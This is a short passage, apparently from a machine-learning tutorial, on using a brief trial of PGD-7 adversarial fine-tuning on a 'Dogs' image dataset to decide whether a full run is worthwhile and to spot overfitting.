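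A short trial can show whether to commit to a full run of adversarial fine-tuning. In the Dogs example, five epochs with PGD-7, starting from the clean-trained head, take 480,000 passes, fewer than one complete run of clean fine-tuning. If the trial model already has higher robust validation accuracy than the best clean-trained model at similar clean accuracy, the longer run is probably worthwhile. If robust accuracy rises on the training images but not on the validation images, the dataset is probably too small, and more adversarial epochs will mostly increase overfitting.
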